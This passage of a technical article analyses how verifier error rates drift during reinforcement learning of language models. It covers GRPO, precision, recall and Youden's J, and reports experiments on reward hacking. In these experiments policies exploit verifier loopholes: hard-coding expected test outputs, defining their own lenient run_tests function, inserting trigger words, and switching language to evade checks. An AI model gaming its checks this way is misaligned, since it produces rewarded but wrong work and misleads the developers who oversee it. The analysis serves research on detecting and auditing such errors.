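# Tracking changes in verifier error during reinforcement learning

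## Verifiers, their errors and the policy that produces the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic check called the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe for language models, gave the method its name. Developers first applied it to mathematics and programming and have since extended it, with looser checks, to medicine, science and open-ended writing.

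Verifiers make mistakes. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover, and a correct answer can fail a check because the model wrote it in an unexpected format. To find out how often this happens, a developer can compare the verifier's results with trusted judgements on a sample of answers. The measured error rates describe that sample, but training changes the answers the model writes, and the verifier's error rates on the new answers may be higher or lower even though the verifier itself hasn't changed. This change is verifier error drift, and it is hard to track mainly because trusted judgements are expensive.

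### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at a given training step.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks the training loop into four steps. The policy samples a group of answers to a prompt. The verifier gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. It then changes the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The next round samples from the updated policy.

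A common algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the group. Each rollout i gets a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

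Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts seven, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about +0.38 and the rejected one about −2.65. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The training run in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by a small one inflates the advantages on prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

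The formula's only information about correctness is the verifier's rewards. If one of the two accepted answers in the first example is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### Kinds of verifier

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with an answer key. Some matchers require an exact string match, while others, like the mathematics verifier in *Olmo 3*, tidy the notation and test for equality with a symbolic algebra package. Unit tests run the policy's program on inputs with known outputs, and the policy usually receives a reward only if the program passes every test. A model judge is a second language model that reads the answer, sometimes with a reference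 answer, and returns a verdict. A learned reward model is a network, typically trained on human preferences, that gives an answer a numerical score, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes.

Some verifiers return a score, but the definitions below require a yes or a no. With a reward model, one has to pick a threshold, which also affects the error rates. With a rubric, a judge checks a list of criteria separately and combines the results into a weighted total, so it is natural to measure errors on each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does this by comparing the training judge with a "golden" judge on the same pairs of response and criterion.

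### Verdicts against gold labels

A gold label is a trusted judgement of whether an answer is correct, and what counts as correct depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning. It is a success if the designer cares only about the answer, but an error the verifier missed if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

Every rollout then falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented and assume 1,000 rollouts, 600 of them correct.

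| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 540 (true positives) | 40 (accepted errors, or false positives) |
| Verifier rejects | 60 (false negatives) | 360 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 540 out of 580, or 93%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 540 out of 600, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 40 out of 400, or 10%.

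The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It is easily confused with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision, or about 7% in the table. Some papers track this second share directly, including *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which calls it the hacked share.

Youden's J, a summary statistic from medical testing, is recall minus the false-positive rate:

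J = recall − false-positive rate

In the table, J is 0.8. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J.

The statistic matters for training because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is the recall for correct answers and the false-positive rate for wrong ones. The subtraction removes what these averages share and leaves their difference, J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and Rad and colleagues show that correct answers then have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. On a prompt with the proportions in the table, the gap is about 1.62, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier. When J is 0, training doesn't favour correct answers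 on average, and when J is negative, it favours wrong ones.

### Rates that depend on the policy

Phrases such as "this verifier has a recall of 90%" leave something out. Recall is an average over correct answers, and some process had to produce those answers. In symbols, for one prompt x and a policy π,

recall = Σ π(y | x) · V(x, y) / Σ π(y | x)

where both sums run over the correct answers y, and V(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. V does not involve the policy. The weights π(y | x) do. The false-positive rate has the same form with sums over wrong answers, and precision has it with sums over accepted ones. Moya and colleagues put the matter in terms of sets: for a fixed verifier, the set of correct answers and the set of accepted errors stay the same throughout training, while the policy samples from them with different frequencies.

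A matcher that compares strings rejects "1/2" when the answer key is "0.5". If a policy writes 40% of its correct answers as fractions and the matcher rejects exactly those, the matcher's recall is 60%. With a policy that writes 5% of its correct answers as fractions, the same matcher's recall is 95%. Recall therefore depends on both the matcher and the policy, so it can change within a single run as training changes the policy.

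Medical researchers have known about the same problem for decades and call it the spectrum effect. In their terms, recall is sensitivity, one minus the false-positive rate is specificity, and precision is positive predictive value. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity, the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, does not specify which population those people come from. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a pregnancy test to show why this matters. In an antenatal clinic, nearly everyone is either clearly pregnant or very unlikely to be, so the test appears accurate. In the wider community, some women are in the first days of pregnancy, when any test is more likely to err.

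Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compared hospital patients with clear-cut infections against healthy-looking controls, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the second, which covered the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If one patient in ten has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. A developer who relies on an audit of the wrong policy is in much the same position as a doctor who relies on the first report.

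The distribution includes prompts as well as answers, so a rate for a whole run averages over both, and pooled precision gives more weight to the prompts on which the verifier accepts more answers. The training run in *Olmo 3* discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward, so only some of the policy's answers shape the update, and the verifier's precision on those may differ from its precision on all of them. Auditors have to specify whether they sample from all the answers or only from those kept after filtering. They should also draw answers with the same sampling settings as training, since a policy that always writes its most likely answer produces a different mix from one that samples at random.

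### Random and systematic errors

How much the rates can change depends on the kind of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random when, given the gold label, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer. In the standard model of random error, the verifier reverses its verdict with one fixed probability for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay constant whatever the policy writes. Precision can still change, because it also depends on the share of answers that are correct. Statisticians call a change in that share label shift when nothing else about the answers changes.

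A systematic error depends on the prompt and the answer. The verifier might accept any wrong number close enough to the right one, or any answer that contains a particular word. Suppose it accepts every answer containing the word "Certainly" and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its false-positive rate is then the share of the policy's wrong answers that contain the word, so if that share grows from 2% to 50% during training, the rate does too. The policy can learn to produce such a trigger, which raises the false-positive rate, or to avoid one that gets correct answers rejected, which lowers the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They separate these from errors tied to particular prompts, such as those with a wrong answer key, because the policy does not choose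 its prompts.

An exact-match program makes no random errors, because it always returns the same verdict for the same answer. Treating its errors as random assumes that they are spread evenly across all correct answers and evenly across all wrong ones, which looks optimistic for a checker whose mistakes come from notation or missing tests. J alone can mislead for the same reason. It combines average error rates on the current answers into one number, and the policy may learn to produce answers that trigger one verifier's errors much more easily than another's, even if both verifiers have the same J.

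### Changes to the verifier itself

Error rates can also change because someone changed the verifier, for example by updating a library, rewording a judge prompt or adding a unit test. The effect can be large. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports that two configurations of one answer-checking library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they checked. Sometimes the change is part of the training method, as in the iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which keeps retraining the reward model on new samples from the policy.

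When the answers drift, a developer needs new labels or a correction to the old ones. When the verifier changes, the developer needs to run the new version on stored answers, whose gold labels remain valid. To tell the two apart, the developer can keep a fixed set of old rollouts and periodically rerun the verifier on them. If the verdicts change, the verifier has changed. If the verdicts and the standard for gold labels stay the same but the error rates on new rollouts change, the answers have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The check works best when the verifier is repeatable, which takes some effort with a model judge. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a judge that always picks its most likely output and runs on fixed hardware and software, which makes its verdicts almost deterministic.

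*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming environment in which an answer can define its own function called run_tests, which the grader then executes. This is better counted as a systematic error than as a change to the verifier, because the grading code is identical at every step and accepts any program that includes a sufficiently lenient test. The verifier itself would have changed if an answer had overwritten the grader's files, so that later answers were graded by a different rule.

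### Audits and the supply of gold labels

An audit measures the verifier's errors by collecting gold labels for a sample of rollouts. Training records cannot replace it, as Moya and colleagues prove for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. The rollouts, rewards and updates in a run depend on the verifier's verdicts, so they would be the same whether some of the accepted answers were wrong or none were. No analysis of these records can distinguish the two cases without outside information about correctness.

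The rates an audit can measure depend on which rollouts it covers. Li and colleagues send only accepted rollouts to the stronger check, which is enough to measure precision. Measuring recall and the false-positive rate also requires knowing how many of the rejected answers were correct, so in general an audit has to label some rejected answers too. The exception is when the verifier never rejects a correct answer, as both of these papers assume. Recall is then 100%, and every rejected answer is known to be wrong.

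Gold labels are scarce because, as Egashira and colleagues note, the ground-truth verifier is often too expensive or technically infeasible to run during training, so developers use a cheaper, imperfect one instead. The number of rollouts to label adds to the problem. The runs by Egashira and colleagues, on arithmetic problems with small models, generate 256 rollouts per step for up to 500 steps, or as many as 128,000 in all. They chose arithmetic partly because a program can supply every gold label. For most tasks the gold label comes from a person, a fuller test suite, or stronger models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a panel of three frontier models as its reference and keeps the panel out of training. These reference labels also contain errors, which affect any audit that relies on them. Li and colleagues state that they assume their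 strong verifier is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy.

Sample size limits what an audit can detect. With 200 randomly chosen accepted answers and a true precision of 90%, the standard error of the estimate is about 2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many labels, all from the same checkpoint.

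## How training changes precision and recall

During training, the policy answers correctly more often, and the kinds of correct and wrong answers it writes also change. Both changes affect precision and can cancel out, so precision can stay steady throughout a run even as the false-positive rate rises many times over.

### Precision, accuracy and types of answer

Let a be the policy's accuracy, the share of its rollouts that are correct. Write TPR for recall (the true-positive rate) and FPR for the false-positive rate. Correct answers that the verifier accepts make up a·TPR of all rollouts, and accepted errors make up (1 − a)·FPR, so

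precision = a·TPR / (a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR)

The relation is easier to use as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [a / (1 − a)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends only on how often the policy is right. If accuracy rises while TPR and FPR stay put, precision rises. The second factor changes when the mix of answers changes. To see how, sort the wrong answers into types. If w_k is the share of wrong answers that belong to type k, and f_k is the share of that type that the verifier accepts, then

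FPR = Σ w_k · f_k

Recall is the same kind of average, taken over types of correct answer. If the types are narrow enough that the verifier treats all answers of one type alike, each f_k depends only on the verifier and stays fixed during training, while the shares w_k depend on the policy and can change.

At the start of an invented training run, the policy is right 20% of the time and the verifier's recall is 90%. Of the wrong answers, 98% are ordinary mistakes, and the verifier accepts 3% of those. The other 2% use a loophole, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and the verifier always accepts them. The false-positive rate is therefore 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 1, or 4.9%, and precision is 82%.

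Later in the run, the policy is right 70% of the time, and 40% of its wrong answers use the loophole. Recall is still 90%. The false-positive rate is now 0.60 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 1, or 42%, and precision is 83%.

The false-positive rate has risen more than eightfold, while precision has risen by one percentage point. In the odds formula, the first factor grew just over ninefold, from 1/4 to 7/3, but the rise in FPR offset nearly all of that increase. Had FPR stayed at 4.9%, precision would have reached 98%. Accepted errors have also grown from 4% to 12.5% of all rollouts.

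An auditor who labels only accepted answers would measure precision of 82% and then 83%, and might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. Labelling some rejected answers as well would expose the change. Reading the accepted errors and sorting them by type would also expose it, without extra labels, because the loophole accounts for 40% of them at the start and 96% later. Precision holds steady only while accuracy keeps climbing and offsets the rising false-positive rate. If accuracy sticks at 70% and the loophole spreads to 90% of the wrong answers, precision drops to 70%, long after the false-positive rate began to rise.

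Changes in recall are harder to predict. Recall rises if the policy stops using notations that the verifier rejects. But a better policy also solves problems that it used to fail, and the verifier may wrongly reject more of the correct answers to those problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, tested outside reinforcement learning, that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. At those rates, recall would be 97% if 5% of the policy's correct answers came from the hard group and the rest from the easy group. If the hard group's share rose to 40%, recall would fall to 80%.

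### What selection alone does

We assumed in that example that the loophole would grow. A simpler question is how the rates change if training only favours accepted answers over rejected ones, and favours all accepted answers to a prompt equally.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives exactly this behaviour for an idealised GRPO. The version analysed there includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the policy and a reference policy, which here is the model as it stood before training. Suppose that each round finds the best possible policy for its objective, without the usual limits on how far one update may go. The new probability of an answer is then its probability under the reference policy, times exp(A/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here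 A is the answer's advantage in the previous round and β is the weight of the penalty. On a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage takes only two values, so all accepted answers get one multiplier and all rejected answers get another. The ratio between the multipliers is

m = exp( 1 / (β·√(p(1 − p))) )

where p is the share of answers that the verifier accepted in the previous round (the formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero). With the starting rates above, p is 22%, and a β of about 0.8 makes m about 20 in the first round. Smaller penalties make it larger.

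Now apply m = 20 to the starting policy, treating its rates as the rates on one prompt:

- Recall was 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1 that the verifier accepts a correct answer. The odds become 180 to 1, and recall is 99.4%.
- The false-positive rate was 4.9%, or odds of about 0.052 to 1. The odds become 1.04 to 1, and the rate is 51%.
- Precision is still 82%, because every accepted answer, right or wrong, got the same multiplier.

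Accuracy on the prompt goes from 20% to 70%. In general its odds change by the factor

(1 + (m − 1)·TPR) / (1 + (m − 1)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the starting rates. As m grows without limit, recall and the false-positive rate both approach 100%, and accuracy approaches 82%, the precision that the prompt started with. At that point the verifier accepts everything, all advantages are zero, and further training has nothing to work with. Egashira and colleagues give the same explanation for runs that stall below the accuracy they would have reached with a perfect verifier.

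None of this required the policy to discover a loophole. In the calculation, the loophole grows only to 21% of wrong answers, while the verifier's acceptance rate on "ordinary" mistakes rises from 3% to 38%. That rate rises because the verifier always accepts a few of these mistakes and always rejects the rest, and selection shifts the policy towards the ones it accepts. A developer who tracked the known loophole and assumed that the acceptance rate on other mistakes would stay at 3% would miss more than half of the new false-positive rate.

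### Why random errors behave differently

The calculation assumes that the verifier returns the same verdict each time it sees the same answer. Suppose instead that it decides at random for each rollout, accepting any correct answer with probability 90% and any wrong one with probability 4.9%. Random acceptances make some wrong answers slightly more likely after one batch, but those answers have no better chance of being accepted in the next. Because every wrong answer has the same expected reward, the policy can't learn to favor particular ones. Correct answers still have a higher expected reward than wrong ones, so accuracy still rises.

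The columns below all start from the same policy and the same verifier rates, and all end at 70% accuracy.

| | Start | Loophole spreads to 40% of wrong answers | Selection alone | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 99.4% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 4.9% | 42% | 51% | 4.9% |
| Precision | 82% | 83% | 82% | 98% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

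A developer can't predict from the first column which of the other three to expect. A single audit can estimate the starting rates, but not whether the errors behind them will recur when the policy writes the same answers again. Running the verifier twice on the same rollouts would help, since a verdict that repeats reflects the answer rather than random variation in the verifier.

Most evidence suggests that the errors of real answer checkers do not fit the random column. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts from a small Qwen model and scored them with rule-based checkers. Errors clustered within groups, with a correlation of 0.53. By the usual survey-sampling formula, eight answers to one prompt then give about as much information on the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation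 depended on how the answer was written. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin points out that some of this may reflect the difficulty of the prompts, since errors that are independent on each prompt still look correlated when prompts with different error rates are pooled. The result is good evidence that errors do not occur independently at a single rate across all answers, but weaker evidence that a policy could learn to exploit the pattern.

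### Pooling over prompts

Selection alone does not change precision on any given prompt, but it can change precision for the run as a whole because it changes each prompt's share of the accepted answers.

Suppose a run has two prompts, one easy and one hard. The verifier accepts 50% of the answers to the easy prompt, and 95% of those are correct. It accepts 5% of the answers to the hard prompt, and 30% of those are correct. Precision pooled over both prompts is 89%. If training multiplies the odds of acceptance by 20 on both prompts, the acceptance rates rise to 95% and 51%. Precision on each prompt stays the same, but the hard prompt's share of accepted answers grows from about a tenth to over a third, so pooled precision falls to 72%.

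A drop like this is easy to mistake for a sign that the policy has found a new exploit. Comparing precision prompt by prompt, or at least within bands of difficulty, would separate the two explanations, but it would leave fewer gold labels for each comparison when they are already scarce.

### When precision itself falls

Real training multiplies the probabilities of accepted answers by different factors, because each update changes parameters that all answers share. An update that makes correct answers more likely may increase the probability of accepted errors by a larger factor. Moya and colleagues work out when this happens.

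They divide rollouts into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. Let c be the probability of a correct answer and e the probability of an accepted error. Then p = c + e is the acceptance rate, q = e/p is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and precision is 1 − q. The quantity they follow is the log-odds

z = log(e/c) = log(q / (1 − q))

which rises exactly when precision falls.

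Each group has an average score, written s_c, s_e or s_r for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. This is the gradient of the log of the group's probability, or in other words the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make the group more likely as fast as possible. Training moves the parameters along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate. The log-odds therefore change at the rate (s_e − s_c)·g, which is positive if the update does more for accepted errors than for correct answers. The gradient g is itself a combination of the three scores, and substituting it gives

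dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (s_e − s_c)·(s_c − s_r) + q·‖s_e − s_c‖² ]

The second term in the brackets is hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward, so they push the update towards producing more of them, in proportion to their share q. The term is never negative and, with scores held fixed, it grows with q, so this push strengthens as accepted errors become more common.

The first term is what Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage. It compares two directions, the one that favours correct answers over rejected ones and the one that favours accepted errors over correct answers. If they point the same way, learning to be right also makes the policy better at producing accepted errors, and the term is positive. If they point in opposite ways it is negative and works against hack bias. Precision falls when the sum is positive. Where the scores of the two accepted groups differ, that means

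q > −(s_e − s_c)·(s_c − s_r) / ‖s_e − s_c‖²

The threshold can lie below 0, in which case precision falls whatever its current value, or above 1, in which case it rises.

The experiments test the condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified setting in which the policy picks from a fixed list of answers to each prompt and the gradients can be computed exactly. The verifier accepts two thirds of the answers at the start. In the main configuration, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the threshold is q = 25%. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. When q started at 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and when q started at 50%, correctness declined throughout.

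In another of their comparisons, they kept the starting acceptance rate and the starting q of 30%, and changed only the features of the rejected answers, so that initial leakage was +1 in one run and −3 in the other. Correctness rose briefly and then began to fall in the +1 run, but rose throughout the −3 run. Both runs started with the same precision, recall and false-positive rate, so even a perfect audit of the verifier at the start could not have distinguished them.

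#### Reward up, correctness down

Falling precision does not have to mean that the policy is getting worse. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is c = p(1 − q), and it falls only when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The right-hand side is the gain in correct answers from a rising acceptance rate, and the left-hand side is the loss from a worsening mix. In the bandit's main configuration, at the starting policy, the gain is about 0.035 per unit of training time and the loss is 0.006 when q is 30%. When q is 50%, the gain is 0.031 and the loss is 0.037, so correctness falls from the first step. The reward cannot fall in this model, because the parameters always move in the direction that raises it. Any decline in correctness therefore comes with a rising reward, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Moya and colleagues produced the same pattern with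 GRPO on a small language model, in a task built around a loophole. Of the final policy's answers, 99.4% were accepted and 2.2% were correct.

#### How much the equation assumes

The analysis holds the verifier and the mix of prompts fixed and assumes no false negatives. The last assumption matters less for precision than for total correctness. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the equation still describes the accepted answers, provided that s_c is the average score of the correct answers among them, but total correctness also depends on the rejected correct answers.

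The more serious idealisation is gradient flow, in which the parameters follow the exact gradient continuously. Actual runs take finite steps using gradients estimated from sampled answers, often with an optimiser that rescales the gradient, a KL penalty and a limit on the size of updates. They also use GRPO's normalisation within groups, which the equation leaves out. In the bandit, discrete steps stayed within about 0.01 of the flow even at the largest learning rate tested, but those steps used exact gradients. The condition also gives the direction of change only at the current policy, and the scores change as training proceeds.

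Nobody can simply read the two terms off a training run either, because computing them requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. The equation is more useful for reasoning about what makes a loophole dangerous. In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer in each group and the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each. The rate is then

dz/dt = (1 − p)(e − c)

and precision falls only if accepted errors are already more common than correct answers. That sounds reassuring for a verifier with 82% precision. But split the correct answers evenly over n different forms, each with its own parameter, and the same calculation gives (1 − p)(e − c/n). An accepted error that the policy always writes in the same way now only has to be more common than one form of the correct answer. If correct answers make up 18% of rollouts, spread over five forms, a single accepted error at 4% already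 gains on them. A loophole that works with the same few lines of code on every problem could have this kind of advantage over honest solutions, which have to differ, though a neural network's shared parameters make the comparison much less tidy.

Egashira and colleagues measured something close to leakage in language models. They made a verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen phrase. They then computed each phrase's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the answers that contain it. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in better-than-average answers. Phrases with a positive value spread even when they were rare at first, because learning to answer correctly also made the policy use them more, and accuracy then levelled off. Phrases with a negative value died out harmlessly if they were rare, but caused accuracy to collapse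 if they were common. Unlike the scores in the equation, conditional advantage needs only a sample of gold-labelled answers and a guess at the trigger, so a developer could estimate it before training for any suspected loophole.

### If the error rates stayed fixed

Rad and colleagues reach a much simpler conclusion by assuming that all errors are random. In the basic version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, accuracy on a prompt follows

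da/dt = η · (J/σ) · a²(1 − a)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except Youden's J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If it is zero, accuracy drifts, and if it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. The size of J affects only the speed, and they estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. They summarise this as "rate, not fate". Adding a KL penalty changes the endpoint: accuracy settles at a level between the extremes, above the reference policy's if J is positive and below it if J is negative.

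They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| J | False-positive rate | Correct answers rejected | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
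| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear in Rad and colleagues' runs, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

With fixed rates and a positive J, precision can only improve, because the odds formula then depends only on accuracy. Systematic errors remove this guarantee. Under pure selection, the sign of J still gives the direction of accuracy, since the odds are multiplied by a factor that is above 1 exactly when recall exceeds the false-positive rate. However, J shrinks towards zero as the verifier comes to accept everything, and accuracy stops at the starting precision. With shared parameters, the sign of J can give the wrong direction. In the bandit run that began at q = 50%, the verifier accepted every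 correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so J was 0.5, yet correctness fell from the beginning.

Rad and colleagues note that the two rates may drift in practice, and suggest that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment. That seems too optimistic, because a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts earns as much reward as any correct answer, no matter how many other wrong answers the verifier rejects.

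Gupta and Joshi's survey describes some work that advises developers to choose verifiers for precision and other work that advises choosing them for J, and it leaves the disagreement unresolved. Either measure can be high while the other is low. In the invented run, precision held at 82–83% while J fell from 0.85 to 0.48. If the same verifier, at its starting rates, checked a policy that is right only 2% of the time, J would be 0.85 and precision 27%. The two rows with J = 0.3 in the table suggest that precision affects the speed of training even when errors are random. For a policy as accurate as the untrained model, precision would be 100% in the first of those rows and 17% in the second, and the first run ended higher. Reporting recall, the false-positive rate and the policy's accuracy separately for each checkpoint lets readers calculate both precision and J and see which of the three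 rates has changed.

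## Measured changes in answer checkers and unit tests

Changes in error rates vary widely across training experiments with programmed verifiers. In one experiment, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. In another, the share of accepted answers that were wrong hardly changed over 800 steps. The two experiments involved very different kinds of error, which probably explains most of the difference.

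### Errors added to a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues started with an error-free verifier and added one kind of error at a time. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each step, the policy answered 64 new questions four times each, and the researchers computed both error rates on all 256 rollouts.

Even with every rollout labelled, one step gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. A policy that is right 80% of the time produces about 51 wrong answers per step, so a false-positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The observed changes were much larger.

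They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Before training, the models answered about 21% and 16% of questions correctly. Their accuracy afterwards, on 500 new questions, was:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
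| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. With this kind of error, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Training stalled because almost every rollout received the reward. For the same reason, the verifier's precision at the end of these runs matched the policy's accuracy, roughly 69% for Qwen and 54% for OLMo.

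A policy that is getting better at arithmetic probably makes smaller mistakes, and a tolerant verifier accepts more of them, so the rise does not prove that the policy learned to produce near misses because the verifier accepts them. Running the tolerant verifier on rollouts from the error-free run would show how much of the rise comes from ordinary improvement. The old false-positive rate is out of date whatever the cause, so the distinction does not matter to an auditor.

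Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided tolerance, where the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, so its false-positive rate was lower at the start. The rate still rose to nearly 100%, and the policies, especially OLMo, ended up less accurate than with the two-sided tolerance. A developer comparing false-positive rates before training would therefore have chosen the worse verifier. The one-sided tolerance probably did more harm because the policy learns to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

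False negatives, by contrast, became less common during training. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so the false-negative rate started close to 100%. It fell quickly once the policy learned to avoid the rule. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but repeated words in a way that made the language-detection software misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a perfect verifier.

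Two errors in the same verifier can interact. When the researchers combined the English rule with the "Certainly" loophole, and gave the English rule priority when both applied, Qwen again switched to Chinese. This kept it from writing "Certainly", and training was only delayed. Under the same verifier, OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely. Measuring each error separately would not have predicted either result.

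The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 250-step run with a 32-billion-parameter model. It was less stable when training began from an instruction-tuned Qwen model rather than a base model. The instruction-tuned model never wrote the word "python", so the false-positive rate for that loophole stayed at zero. It did worse than the base models with near misses, and its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%, where it levelled off.

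### Predicting which errors spread

The words "Certainly" and "python" each guarantee a reward. Policies that exploited "Certainly" lost only some accuracy, because after writing the word they mostly went on to solve the problem properly. Policies that exploited "python" lost nearly all their accuracy, because to work the word into their answers they wrote code, made up its output, and copied the invented number into the answer.

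Conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier, puts a number on this difference. To test it as a predictor, Egashira and colleagues sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different phrase as the loophole. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

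| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases "let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage. The policy stopped using "let me verify" and learned arithmetic about as well as with a perfect verifier. With "reason step by", which was about twice as common, the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

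Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy in these experiments follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit that rule. "To the result" has the largest product and "let me verify" has a negative one, but the phrase with the most negative product had the worst outcome, and the phrase with a mildly negative product had the best. It seems safer to use the two numbers separately, with conditional advantage as a guide to whether learning the task will spread the trigger and initial frequency as a guide to whether the trigger is common enough to spread on its own.

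The test also leaves out rare loopholes, which an auditor is most likely to miss. Even the rarest phrases appeared in one answer out of twenty, so an auditor would easily find them in a sample of a few hundred.

### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

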